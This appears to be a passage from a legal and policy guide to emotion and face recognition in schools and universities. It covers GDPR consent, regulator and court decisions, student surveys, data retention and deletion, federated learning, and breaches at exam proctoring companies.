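| Law | Bans inferring emotions in education? | Consent | Storage | Who can enforce it | Covers systems that identify no one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FERPA | No | Written, for disclosure; exceptions for vendors | No general deadline | Department of Education | No, unless a record can be linked to a student |
| US: COPPA, under 13 | No | Parent, or school for educational use | Written time limit | FTC, state attorneys general | Yes, if an online service collects the child's image |
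| Kansas and Tennessee | No | Written | No limit in the consent rule | In Kansas, attorney general and district attorneys | Yes |
| New York's school ban | No, only face recognition | Cannot lift the ban | Not applicable | State education authorities | No |
| Illinois privacy act | No | Written | Up to three years after last contact | Individuals, through the courts | Disputed |
| United Kingdom | No | One of several legal bases | No longer than necessary | ICO; individuals, through the courts | Yes, if students are identifiable in the video |
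| China | No | Separate consent for sensitive data, with exceptions; parent's under 14 | Shortest period necessary | Internet regulator; individuals, through the courts | Yes under the 2021 law if students are identifiable; probably not under the 2025 rules |
| India, from May 2027 | No, schools are exempt from the ban on monitoring children | Schools need no parental consent | Until the purpose ends, but at least a year for some data | Data Protection Board | Yes, if students are identifiable |

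## Testing whether consent is valid

A school that may lawfully use a system still needs a legal ground, such as consent, for processing its students' personal data. Consent cannot lift the EU's ban on inferring emotions in education, but it matters for systems outside the ban, such as a practice tool for trainee actors, and for schools in the United Kingdom, where the UK GDPR sets the same conditions for consent.

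### What valid consent requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal stops the processing from then on but does not make earlier processing unlawful. The school must also be able to prove that each person consented.

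Suppose the parents of Mai, the invented fourteen-year-old who frowned at a maths problem, receive twelve pages of enrolment papers from her school. Page nine includes the sentence "We use smart classroom technology to personalise learning; tick here if you object." If they leave the box blank, they have not consented, because consent requires a clear action. Changing the box to "tick here if you agree" would not be enough, because the request must also be separate from other matters. For consent to be specific, the form needs separate choices for taking attendance, scoring emotions and letting the vendor train its software on the recordings. For it to be informed, Mai's parents need to know that the software assigns emotions to her face, who sees the results and how often they are wrong. If the product performed like the classroom detector that Bosch and colleagues tested, the school should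 state on the form that it detects boredom only slightly better than guessing.

Better drafting can fix all of this, but it cannot change the school's power over Mai. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, organisations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, especially if one is a public authority. Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, explained what this means for schools in its decision *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019). Students depend on their school for grades, student funding and education, and so for their chances of work or further study. The authority therefore considers this relationship as well as the choice offered. A student who can tick "no" may still worry about what the teacher will think of them for doing so.

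### Parents, older pupils and adult students

The GDPR sets an age limit for consent only for online services offered directly to children. For these services, a parent must consent for a child under 16, although EU countries can lower the limit to 13, and the United Kingdom has also set it at 13. A homework app sold to families would come under this rule if the company relied on consent. For a camera run by the school, a pupil's ability to consent depends on national law and on whether the pupil understands what is at stake.

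Schools can easily underestimate their pupils' ability to decide about consent. In the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the regulator criticised a secondary school for letting only parents opt out of face recognition. Most of its pupils, who were aged 11 to 18, were competent to decide for themselves, so the arrangement deprived them of their rights. A school should therefore ask older pupils directly, even where another law also requires a parent's signature. If a parent agrees and a fourteen-year-old refuses, it is safest to treat the answer as no.

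A parent's signature does not remove the imbalance of power, because the parent knows the child will be in that classroom tomorrow. University students sign for themselves, but their lecturers still grade them. Adults can better understand the request, so their consent is better informed but not necessarily freer.

### Other legal grounds

A state school can process personal data without consent if this is necessary for a public task set by law. Datainspektionen accepted that Swedish schools may keep attendance records on this ground, because the law requires students to attend and schools to report absences. But it found no explicit legal basis for recording attendance with sensitive data or by more intrusive means. Swedish law requires more precise legislation for more serious intrusions.

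The same reasoning is a problem for emotion recognition. Teachers have always been able to notice when a student is lost without analysing thirty faces every second. Noticing this is part of teaching, which is a public task, but it does not follow that the school may use such analysis to do it.

Private schools and universities may be able to rely on their legitimate interests instead of consent, but only if those interests outweigh the students' own. The GDPR gives children's interests particular weight, and public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks. Students can object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. So a school that chooses a ground other than consent must still deal with students who refuse.

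A university running a research study may use its public task of research as the legal ground for processing personal data and still ask participants for consent as a matter of research ethics. It should then tell participants that their consent is an ethical requirement, not the legal ground.

### Two definitions of biometric data

Processing some kinds of personal data requires a special legal ground as well as an ordinary one. Whether this applies to emotion readings depends on how the law defines biometric data. The AI Act's broader definition covers emotion readings even if they can't identify anyone, whereas the GDPR's covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Article 9 of the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation processes them to identify someone.

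| Data about Mai | Biometric under the AI Act? | Biometric under the GDPR? | Special ground needed under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face template that registers her attendance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurements of her brow and mouth that produce "anger, 0.14" | Yes | Only if they could identify her | Not if nobody uses them to identify her |
| An engagement score of 49 stored under her name | Probably | No | Not normally |
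| A warning that she may be depressed | Probably | No | Yes, because it concerns her health |

Even where Mai's scores need no special ground, they still need an ordinary one.

The special ground that schools usually consider is explicit consent, meaning an express statement that covers the sensitive data. Explicit consent must be as freely given as ordinary consent, so a school cannot rely on it if its students are not free to refuse. The main alternative is a substantial public interest set out in law. The ICO's *Case study* on schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, classes the face template that a canteen till compares with a pupil's face as special category data. If a classroom product recognises students to file their emotion scores under the right names, the recognition needs a special ground even if the scores do not.

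A school can collect health data without realising it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from them. A single reading of "sad" reveals little about a student's health, but if a counsellor uses a term's worth of readings to look for depression, they are much closer to a health record, even if the vendor calls them something else.

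### Three decisions on face recognition

The best guidance on consent in schools comes from two regulators and a court that dealt with face recognition. The Swedish case is the most instructive because the school had been fairly careful. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå filmed 22 students for three weeks as they entered a classroom and compared their faces with stored pictures to take attendance. Guardians gave explicit consent. Students who declined went through the usual roll call, and participants could withdraw. The pictures stayed on an offline computer in a locked cabinet. The school board said a roll call took ten minutes per lesson and that the technology would save 17,280 hours a year.

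Datainspektionen fined the board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, and warned it against using the system again. It held that students could not freely consent because attendance checks are compulsory and have consequences for them. It contrasted this with school photographs, for which a government inquiry had thought consent could be valid. It also noted that the GDPR has no exception for pilots. IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school* explains that the board also broke the rules on data minimisation, because a school can take attendance in less intrusive ways, and that its risk assessment had not covered the risks to students' rights. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine in June 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

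In December 2018, the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur in France decided to test Cisco's face recognition gates at two secondary schools, in Marseille and Nice. Digital rights and human rights groups and a parents' federation took the council to court. In Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the judges annulled the decision to launch the trial, which had never begun. They held that head teachers, not the region, were responsible for supervising pupils. They also found that a signature on a form did not sufficiently guarantee free and informed consent, because pupils are under the authority of the people running the school. And the region had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the French data protection authority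 had opposed the trials as disproportionate, although the organisers planned to obtain pupils' consent.

Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, with about 1,200 pupils, replaced the fingerprint readers in its canteen with face recognition in March 2023. Until November it assumed that everyone consented unless a parent had opted out. It had not carried out an impact assessment, asked its data protection officer for advice or consulted parents and pupils. The ICO reprimanded the school in July 2024. The formal breach was the missing impact assessment, but the regulator also said that opt-out consent would not have been valid. It welcomed the school's later decision to ask pupils for explicit opt-in consent.

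These decisions differ in how far they rule out consent. The Swedish authority held that no form of consent could justify face recognition for attendance. The French judges objected that the region offered too few safeguards, which leaves open whether better ones would have been enough. The ICO accepted a school asking for consent again, this time properly. The stakes may partly explain the difference, since a pupil who refuses to pay for lunch by face recognition can pay another way, and the school has little reason to mind.

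### What carries over to emotion recognition

The reasoning about power applies to emotion recognition with little change, because it concerns the relationship between school and student rather than the software. The requirements to obtain consent through a clear action and to consider less intrusive methods apply in much the same way, including in pilots. A British school could not defend assumed consent to emotion scoring by saying that its cameras identify no one.

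The findings about sensitive data do not automatically apply to emotion recognition. All three systems fell under Article 9 because they identified pupils. An emotion system that identifies nobody may need only an ordinary legal basis, and its vendor can fairly say that the Skellefteå case differs on this point.

The vendor could also argue that emotion feedback is optional, more like a school photograph than a roll call, because no law requires students to look interested. That might hold for a report that only the student sees. The argument is much weaker if a teacher receives a list of inattentive students, as in Hangzhou, because students then have good reason to wonder how refusing will look.

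Emotion recognition is in one respect harder to consent to than face recognition. A student who agrees to emotion scoring cannot know in advance what the software will report about her, and may never learn that it reported anything. With face recognition at a till, pupils know what the system is meant to find out and will notice when it gets it wrong.

### One camera, thirty families

A canteen till or an entrance gate can scan one face at a time, so one pupil's refusal need not affect anyone else. A classroom camera films everyone, so filming with consent requires every family to agree. If each of 30 families independently agrees with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them agree is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. In a school with 40 such classes, about nine would have full agreement and 31 would have at least one refusal. For a single class to have a 95% chance of full agreement, each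 family would need to agree with a probability of about 99.8%.

Families' decisions are not really independent, because parents talk to each other and a trusted head teacher may persuade most of them at once. Full agreement may therefore occur more than 21% of the time. But if parents sign because nobody wants to be the one who spoils the project, they have not consented freely.

People who agree can also withdraw later. Suppose all thirty agree in September and each has a 1% chance of withdrawing in any month. After nine months, the chance that all thirty are still taking part is about 7%. The camera also records the teacher and any classroom assistants, who depend on the school for their jobs.

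If some people refuse consent, a school must either run the system without including them or keep the camera off. Vendors may offer software that ignores students who refuse, but it must first identify those students, probably with face recognition. Students who wanted the least processing would then have their faces compared with a stored template in every lesson. Blurring a face after detection is a milder form of the same problem, because the software has already processed the image.

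It is better to keep these students out of the image. The school can point the camera at a few rows, or have the camera black out a fixed area before any software analyses the image. Both methods fail when students move around. A better option is to use individual webcams only for students who have agreed, as long as no one else appears in the background.

### A real alternative for those who refuse

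Consent cannot be freely given unless students have an alternative, but offering one is not always enough, as the Skellefteå trial showed. A student who refuses should get the same lesson, help and marks, without having to give a reason or sit in an area known to be for refusers. Someone who does not grade her should collect the consent decisions, and her teacher should not see who refused unless the seating makes it unavoidable. She should be able to switch off her webcam halfway through the year as easily as she switched it on.

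If the software is supposed to tell teachers who needs help, the alternative should do that too. Options that don't need a camera include a button marked "I'm stuck", a short question at the end of the lesson, or a hint after several wrong answers in a learning program.

If the alternative to being filmed is much worse, students who refuse lose out, and their classmates' consent is not free. If it works just as well, the school has trouble explaining why it needs to film anyone. The judges in Marseille raised the same objection about badges. The school can meet both objections only by showing that the camera adds something useful and that students without it are still well taught.

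### The dispute at Nanjing University

A dispute over classroom cameras arose at Nanjing University in November 2026, after the university had refitted 113 classrooms on its Xianlin campus over the summer. The journalist 王 (2026) reports in *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* that the tender documents specified face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and a raised-heads rate. Students then received a notice that the system would record attendance in certain courses for a week. One teacher told a class group that the attendance figures would directly affect students' marks and that they might even lose their exam result. Some students told reporters that the university had not asked for their consent. They worried that the university and a technology company might hold their facial data, and some were uncomfortable with the counting of raised heads even without face recognition.

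The screenshot with the raised-heads figure had circulated online, but the university had not published it. In its reply (南京大学, 2026), the university described the image as someone's personal screenshot from online supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. It denied that attendance would count towards marks and described the attendance count as a trial for its routine mid-term review of teaching. It said the system did not recognise faces, but qualified this with the words "without authorisation". It also said it had dropped the count of raised heads because students now learn in more varied ways.

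In its reply, the university did not explain whose authorisation it meant, and a manager's approval would be very different from a student's. It defended the purchase by citing expert review and public tendering, which protect public money rather than students. In *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, a commentary for the Beijing News, 马 (2026) observes that universities often follow every procurement rule but skip asking staff and students. He wants informed consent to come before cameras and algorithms. An article that China Digital Times translated makes a similar point, that there may be good reasons for such a system but not for imposing it.

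Public accounts don't indicate that the system inferred emotions. But 北京青年报's *智慧教室不能沦为课堂监控工具* (2026), a commentary in the Beijing Youth Daily, warns that smart classrooms can collect students' expressions, and that no clear rules cover who may collect or use them. Other institutions should remember the teacher's message because, even if it was wrong, any student who read it had reason to believe that avoiding the camera would lose them marks. If the university had been relying on consent under the GDPR, that message could have made the whole class's consent invalid.

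### How students react to sensing

The Nanjing complaints came from students who chose to speak up, so they do not show what most students thought. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested reactions more systematically in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, a study of 132 university students in Australia. Each student watched six short videos of a learning program. In one, a hint appeared, and in another, the program announced that a teacher was coming to help. Neither mentioned sensing. The other four showed the same two kinds of help, but told students that the system was either tracking their gaze to detect attention or reading their faces to detect emotion. After each video, students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

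| What the student saw | "I feel anxious" | "It is uncomfortable" to be observed | Learning would be easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, no sensing mentioned | 2.22 | 2.56 | 3.91 |
| Teacher comes, no sensing mentioned | 3.84 | 3.96 | 3.29 |
| Hint, with sensing | 3.93 | 4.11 | 2.88 |
| Teacher comes, with sensing | 4.50 | 4.55 | 2.23 |

The hint was the same in both conditions, but knowing about the sensing turned a mildly positive reaction into a clearly negative one. A school whose students agree to "personalised hints" therefore does not have their consent to the camera used to produce them, and many students might refuse if they knew about it.

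Students disliked gaze tracking about as much as facial emotion recognition. Average discomfort was 4.34 and 4.31 respectively, and no item differed by more than 0.15. A vendor that replaces emotion readings with attention tracking may improve its legal position, but these students would not have felt better about it. They also minded the teacher's visit nearly as much as the sensing. An unrequested visit with no mention of sensing made them about as anxious as a hint with sensing, and 25 students wrote about embarrassment or being judged by others.

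The researchers then gave students fifteen pairs of ethical problems, covering six concerns, and asked them to choose the more worrying problem in each pair. Each concern came up 660 times. Students picked autonomy, meaning a lack of choice about whether and how the technology is used, 515 times (78%), and privacy 462 times (70%). They picked fairness least often, 240 times (36%). The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each concern a strength and predicts how often students will choose it by dividing its strength by the combined strength of the pair. The strengths were 0.39 for autonomy, 0.27 for privacy and 0.08 for fairness, so the model predicts that a student would choose autonomy over privacy 59% of the time and over fairness 83% of the time.

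Fairness may have ranked low because students didn't know about the evidence on bias, or because they wanted to avoid the system altogether. Some students, however, were well aware of bias. An autistic participant expected to attract unnecessary attention, writing, "I often display unusual facial expressions and don't make normal eye contact."

The experiment has weaknesses. The two videos without sensing always came first, so ratings may have declined partly because students got bored or began to guess what the study was about. The statistical test treated ratings by the same person as if they came from different people, so the exact significance levels are unreliable, although this is unlikely to explain differences of more than a full point. The main weakness is that the students imagined a system rather than using one. The Vietnamese students in Nguyen and colleagues' trial, who had taken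 real lessons with emotion recognition, were largely satisfied. People may get used to such systems, or pupils may be polite about a project their school supports. Neither result shows how pupils who were free to refuse would feel after a year.

Unwilling students may also make the data less accurate. One of Han and colleagues' participants expected to have to "act and force myself to look more attentive", and another threatened to come to class in a mask and sunglasses. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Han, Coghlan and colleagues, 2025) had found the same concern in 65 stories that students wrote about classrooms where AI observes them and alerts the teacher. In the stories, students change their behaviour because they are monitored, which makes the system less accurate. *The values of academic integrity in the era of monitoring AI* (Han, Coghlan and colleagues, 2026) argues from a study with 71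 students that such performances also undermine honesty in learning. The stories are evidence of what students fear rather than what they would do, but the student in Hangzhou said that classmates no longer dared to yawn, which suggests that the fear is realistic.

### The case for opt-in pilots

Some trials can still be legitimate. If no student's consent were accepted, a twenty-year-old could volunteer for a medical study but not for an hour of expression analysis. Han and colleagues' participants cared most about having a choice, which an opt-in trial provides. The ICO's response to Chelmer Valley suggests that at least one regulator accepts opt-in consent in a school when the stakes are low. Banning all trials would also prevent anyone from finding out whether the technology helps the students whom teachers overlook.

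The Skellefteå pilot was also opt-in, involved only 22 students, offered an alternative and kept its data in a locked cabinet. But the school still had power over the students, because the pilot took place in ordinary lessons and recorded their attendance, which was compulsory. Consent is more likely to be free if a pilot takes place outside timetabled lessons, as the first EmoSense trials in Singapore did, off site. Researchers who do not teach the participants should recruit them and keep individual results from their teachers. Han and colleagues recommend letting students trigger help themselves and change their consent over time, and a pilot could test both. It should also include a group that gets the same help without a camera.

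Such a pilot is easiest to defend with adults and hardest with young children, who may not understand the request and rarely refuse an adult. Even with valid consent, the students who volunteer are probably those who mind cameras least, so a successful pilot is poor evidence of how other students would fare if the school installed the system in every classroom.

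## Tracing the data and limiting how long they are kept

A school that runs even a small pilot has to decide what happens to the data afterwards. Deleting the video does not delete the emotion scores, and a score is much easier to copy into a school report than an hour of footage. Yet vendors often talk about the video. The founder of the company behind 4 Little Trees, for example, said that it stores none.

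### A record of what one lesson creates

The GDPR requires organisations to keep a record of how they process personal data, including the purposes, the kinds of data, the recipients and, where possible, the deletion dates. An entry such as "classroom analytics" would leave out most of what matters here, so the record below follows one reading of Mai, the invented student, from the camera to the last copy. It assumes that her school may lawfully use the system and wants only live alerts. The deletion times are suggestions, because the GDPR sets no fixed periods.

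| Item | Who holds it | Can anyone link it to Mai? | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | School's camera server | Yes, from her face and seat | Within seconds, after analysis |
| Face crop | Computer running the software | Yes, from her face | With the video |
| Numerical face features | The same computer or the vendor's server | Often; they may work as a face template | With the video |
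| Emotion probabilities | Vendor's server | Yes, through a login or seating plan | Once averaged, within a minute |
| Engagement score | School's dashboard and vendor's database | Yes | End of the lesson |
| Alert | Teacher's screen, sometimes an inbox | Yes | End of the lesson, unless someone acted on it |
| Logs | Vendor | Usually, through a user number and time | After 30 days, and never with scores in them |
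| Backups | Vendor's hosting company | As easily as the original | Within 30 days of the original |
| Copies for training the vendor's model | Vendor's developers | Usually | Do not allow them |

If the software takes one reading a second, a 45-minute lesson with 30 students produces 30 × 2,700 = 81,000 readings, and a day of five such lessons produces 405,000. Each student accounts for 13,500 readings a day, or about 2.6 million in a school year of 190 days. At 100 bytes per reading, the whole class's readings for a day take up only about 40 megabytes, as much as a few minutes of video, so a school is unlikely to delete them to save space.

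Backups can keep data past the deletion deadline. If the vendor deletes scores after 30 days but keeps each nightly backup for 90, a score from 1 September will still be in the backup made on 1 October, so a copy can remain until 30 December. The school should ask the vendor when the last copy will be deleted.

Automatic deletion does not reach copies saved outside the system, such as the Nanjing University screenshot. According to China Digital Times, it included pictures from what appear to be three cameras as well as the figures. A school that wants only totals should therefore not show staff the pictures.

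A school can test the vendor's answers by setting up an account for a fictitious student and having an adult volunteer sit in front of the camera. The school then asks the vendor for everything stored under that account, and asks again after the deletion date.

### Four duties under the GDPR

Purpose limitation means that the school must decide in advance what the readings are for and not use them for anything incompatible with that purpose. If the readings are meant to show Mai's teacher which pupils are stuck, the head cannot use them to judge the teacher, and the vendor cannot train another product on them just because it has them.

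Under the duty of data minimisation, the school may process only what that purpose requires. A teacher who glances at the dashboard once a minute might need 1,350 values per lesson instead of 81,000. If she looks at it only during the lesson, the school doesn't need to store any of them.

Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. That they may be useful one day is not enough reason to keep them. The GDPR allows longer storage for research with safeguards, but a school cannot turn its ordinary records into a research archive by renaming them. A school that needs data to audit accuracy across groups should collect them separately.

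The duty to keep personal data accurate is the most difficult to meet. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, see "severe tension" between this duty and emotion recognition. They cite a test in which eight commercial programs recognised emotions correctly 48% to 62% of the time. Even at 62%, about 30,800 of the 81,000 readings from one lesson would be wrong. Erasing the readings at the end of the lesson limits the damage, but the teacher would still be using inaccurate data during the lesson.

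### Correcting a feeling nobody can verify

Mai cannot dispute a reading she has never seen. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue that the GDPR's duties to inform people require the school to name only the category of data, such as "emotion data", not the emotion the software detected. The right of access partly fills this gap because Mai can ask for a copy of the data held about her, but she has to know that she can ask, and the readings must still exist.

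Fast deletion can therefore remove evidence that a student needs to challenge a decision. If nobody acted on a reading, Mai loses little when the school deletes it. If her teacher mentioned it to her parents or lowered a participation mark because of it, the school should keep that one reading until she can no longer challenge the decision.

Lawyers disagree about whether an inference can be inaccurate. Some argue that an opinion depends on interpretation, so there is no objective fact to compare it with. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, reply that an opinion consists of facts and a method of interpreting them, and that either can be faulty. A doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would be using an unsound method even if the diagnosis were correct.

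This gives Mai two ways to object without proving what she felt. She can dispute the facts, for example if she had swapped seats and the face was someone else's. Or she can accept that her brow was lowered but dispute the inference that she was angry, citing the research on how often people scowl for other reasons. The second objection applies to every student, so a school that accepts it from Mai will find it hard to keep using the product.

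Accuracy depends on a record's purpose, so it may not be enough for the vendor to answer that the software did report anger. In *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that a candidate's wrong exam answers can be accurate personal data, because the purpose of an exam is to record what the candidate knows. By that reasoning, "anger, 0.30" is accurate in a technical log used to find faults, even if Mai was calm. In a report on her mood, it is accurate only if it matches how she felt.

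Labels showing how data were produced also get lost as the data move. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a case before the European Court of Human Rights in which Swiss police had recorded a woman as a prostitute because of business cards they found on her. Anyone who later read such an entry without knowing its basis would mistake a guess for a fact. The same could happen if a school exported "angry" to a student's file without the name of the software or the probability it assigned.

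Under the GDPR, Mai can require the school to stop using a disputed reading while it checks whether the reading is accurate. If Kupiec is right that nobody can verify inner feelings, the check can never succeed. Since the school must be able to show that it complies with the law, it should erase the reading rather than make Mai prove that she was not angry. Adding a note with her version is a weaker remedy because the original label remains. Asking students to confirm each emotion, as EmoSense does, is better, though a tired student may tap "yes" without checking the label.

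### What the impact assessment must contain

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Monitoring children's faces with new technology almost certainly requires one. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to reduce those risks.

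The data record supplies most of the description. To assess necessity, the school has to compare the camera with alternatives such as an "I'm stuck" button and explain what the camera would add. Risks should be specific enough for someone to check. For example, "if the system wrongly reports anger in 5% of calm moments, most anger alerts may be false" gives a head teacher more to act on than "possible inaccuracy". Each measure should be assigned to a named person and have a date. For instance, a technician could check on the first Monday of each month that last month's scores have been deleted.

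The school must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the views of pupils and parents where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite the measures taken, the school must consult the regulator before starting. A vendor can supply technical facts, but its ready-made assessment cannot cover the school's own seating plans, staff and pupils. The school also needs to review the assessment when something changes, such as when a software update adds emotion readings to a head-counting tool.

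### Designs that collect less

Analysing images on the student's device keeps them off the vendor's server, but the app may still send the result to a teacher. The school's IT staff can check by recording what the app transmits during a test lesson. The type of device can also affect the result. Luján-Mora and two colleagues found that precision varied more on smartphones than on laptops and tablets, so students with cheaper devices could get worse readings.

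Showing only figures for the whole class protects individuals better, but not completely. Suppose 30 students have an average engagement score of 60.00, and it rises to 60.38 when Mai leaves for the nurse. If nobody else's score has changed, hers was 30 × 60.00 − 29 × 60.38, or about 49. Rounding the average to a whole number or updating it only once per lesson would hide this. The vendor may also keep the individual scores even if the teacher never sees them. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga report that some regulators seem to accept that emotion data about unidentifiable passers-by, such as people in front of an advertising screen, are not personal data. A class is different because the teacher knows everyone in it.

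Removing identifying detail can mean blurring faces or replacing names with codes. If the school keeps a list or seating plan that links the codes to names, the readings are still personal data when the school holds them. Blurring a face may also hide its expression, because the features that identify a face overlap with those that form an expression. Luján-Mora and colleagues describe smoothing the face and moving the eyes and mouth to random positions within a standard range. But their software reads emotions from the positions of those same features, and they do not show how these changes can hide a person's identity and preserve the expression.

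Federated learning applies to a different stage, the training of the model. A central server sends the model to many devices, each device adjusts it using its own pictures, and the devices send back only the adjustments. The server averages these, sends out the improved model, and repeats the process. If three devices change one of the model's millions of numbers by +0.06, −0.01 and +0.01, the server changes that number by their average, +0.02.

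The pictures stay where they are, but the adjustments can reveal information about them. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that adjustments or finished models are anonymous. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's data were used in training, or occasionally reconstruct some of the data. It adds that reconstruction is complicated and works for only a fraction of the training data, so the risk is much smaller than with storing children's pictures on a server.

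*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, recommends checking whether an attacker could see a single device's update, watch the model change over time or manipulate it. If so, an organisation should add other protections. With secure aggregation, the server in the example could compute only the sum of +0.06 and not who contributed what. Differential privacy adds random noise so that one person's data make little visible difference, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Neither method prevents a participant from deliberately sending false updates. Federated learning also makes errors in the training data harder to find, because nobody can look at all the pictures together.

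None of these measures protects Mai once the model is in use. A model trained without collecting any pictures can still classify her expression as angry and send that result to her teacher every second.

### The Moodle study

Luján-Mora and colleagues tried federated learning in Moodle with 150 students (average age 21) and 20 teachers at a university technology faculty in Ecuador. The system analysed facial expressions, voice and written text separately on students' devices and combined the three results. Students received messages of encouragement or advice, and teachers saw reports on the class. The abstract reports 87% precision, a 15% rise in participation and a 12% improvement in academic performance.

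Precision is the share of reported emotions that match the reference labels. Of the six emotions listed separately, happiness had the highest precision at 90% and anxiety the lowest at 78%. The simple average of the six is about 84%. The researchers do not explain the 87% figure, which might be higher because happiness and motivation were more frequent. Two educational psychologists reviewed the system's classifications of 120 text examples and agreed with 85% of the happiness labels and 70% of the anxiety labels. Because the examples were text, the review provides little evidence about recognizing emotions from faces. The study reports no comparison with what students said they felt.

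The other two figures compare one semester without the system with one semester with it.

| Measure | Before | After | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation score | 67.5 | 77.6 | 10.1 points | 15% |
| Average grade | 71.2 | 79.7 | 8.5 points | 12% |

The researchers ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the results do not establish cause and effect. Chance probably does not explain the 8.5-point difference in grades. If the reported standard deviations of 7.4 and 6.1 describe individual grades, the difference would be more than six standard errors even with only 58 students, the smaller group in which the researchers assessed usability. The lack of a comparison group is a much more serious problem, because different courses, easier exams or more experience with Moodle could all have raised grades. Teachers also said that stress reports during midterms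 had helped them adjust workloads, and a lighter workload can raise grades without improving learning.

The study also found that students the system classed as motivated had the best grades. But the system checked its emotion predictions partly against later participation and grades. If the researchers then adjusted the model to fit those outcomes, the adjustment created some of the link between emotions and grades.

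The paper's privacy claims are harder to accept than its technical results. It repeatedly describes emotional data as staying on students' devices. Federated training may have kept the photographs there, but the emotion labels evidently left the devices. The paper charts each student's grade beside the student's dominant emotion, which required combining the two. It also describes a restricted dataset of "sensitive emotional information collected from students", and its sample screen for teachers shows one student's forum post labelled with an emotion.

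Statements about consent conflict too. The methods section describes explicit consent from every participant, but the ethics statement says written consent was unnecessary because the study used anonymised data and no confidential personal data. The researchers promise to delete all trace of the data of anyone who withdraws, but do not explain how they would remove the effect of that student's updates from the shared model. The study is reasonable evidence that a system like this can run inside Moodle, but a school should not cite it as proof that emotion recognition raises grades or that federated learning keeps emotions private.

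### Retention and reuse in proctoring policies

Remote proctoring companies publish more about retention than most sellers of classroom emotion recognition, so their policies are a useful guide to what a contract should settle. Respondus' *Additional Privacy Information* sets a default of five years for Respondus Monitor. University of Iowa's *Student privacy in virtual proctoring* gives 365 days as the standard for Honorlock, a competing product. *Data Retention* (2026), from the smaller vendor Proctored One, sets a default of 90 days. According to WUR's *Retention period proctoring*, Wageningen University in the Netherlands chose three months because it needs that long to hold the exam and allow for an appeal against a fraud finding.

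| Policy | Default for recordings | Detail to check |
|---|---|---|
| Respondus | 5 years | The institution can ask for a different period |
| University of Iowa (Honorlock) | 365 days | Schools can shorten or lengthen it |
| Proctored One | 90 days | Database entries remain under codes |
| WUR | 3 months | The period follows from the appeal process |

Of these periods, only Wageningen's comes with a reason tied to students. The Respondus default is twenty times as long, so a recording of an exam taken at 18 could still be on a server when the student is 23. Respondus discloses the default and will shorten it on request, so a university that keeps it must be able to justify that choice. If a university ends its licence, Respondus keeps the data for the full period unless the university asks for deletion.

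Respondus is stricter with its face template. It creates a temporary one to check that the same person stays in front of the camera, and clears it from a server's memory within two days of the exam. But the two-day limit does not cover the other data the software produces under each student's name, including an overall value for the risk of a violation. Similarly, Proctored One deletes recordings after 90 days but only replaces identifying details in its database, which also holds risk scores, so that it can keep producing statistics. It keeps audit logs for 24 months.

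Policies are often less clear about reuse than about retention. Respondus describes the university as the controller and itself as a processor, and under the GDPR a processor may handle data only on the controller's instructions. But its policy also lets staff review recordings to "improve system performance" or "modify Respondus Monitor". That could mean fixing a fault one university reported or developing the product for all customers. A company that uses students' recordings for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. The policy does not list emotion readings, but a school buying an emotion product should expect similar wording. The contract should rule out training on its students' faces.

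### Documented breaches

In June 2020, someone stole data from ProctorU, another exam supervision company. The *ProctorU* entry on Have I Been Pwned, a site that tracks breaches, lists 444,000 user records with names, email and home addresses, phone numbers and scrambled passwords, but no recordings or face data. Tom's Guide's *More than 400,000 hit by data breach at online exam site* reports that a user offered the files on a web forum on 27 July.

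Saylor Academy's *Information about the recent ProctorU data breach* (2020) traces the breach to an old staging server (a machine for testing software before release) that held data from around March 2015 and earlier. If ProctorU had applied even a five-year retention limit to test copies, there would have been almost nothing to steal. A data record that covers only the live system would have omitted that server.

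In *ProctorU data breach*, Alcock (2020) told staff and students at Memorial University in Canada that the breach affected nine of the university's students and that the risk was low, partly because the data were old and the passwords were unreadable. That was reasonable for account details, but students cannot change their faces as they can a password, and a record that a child often seemed sad at fourteen may become more embarrassing over time.

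A second company, Verificient, had to disable its exam service Proctortrack in October 2020. *Online proctor service ProctorTrack disables service after hack* (Dissent, 2020) reports that the hacker had emailed students from the company's own support account. Students would have had little reason to distrust such a message, so a school needs a way to warn them that doesn't depend on the vendor. In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Verificient now commits to destroying data after a set retention period, and a school should write that period into its contract as a number of days.

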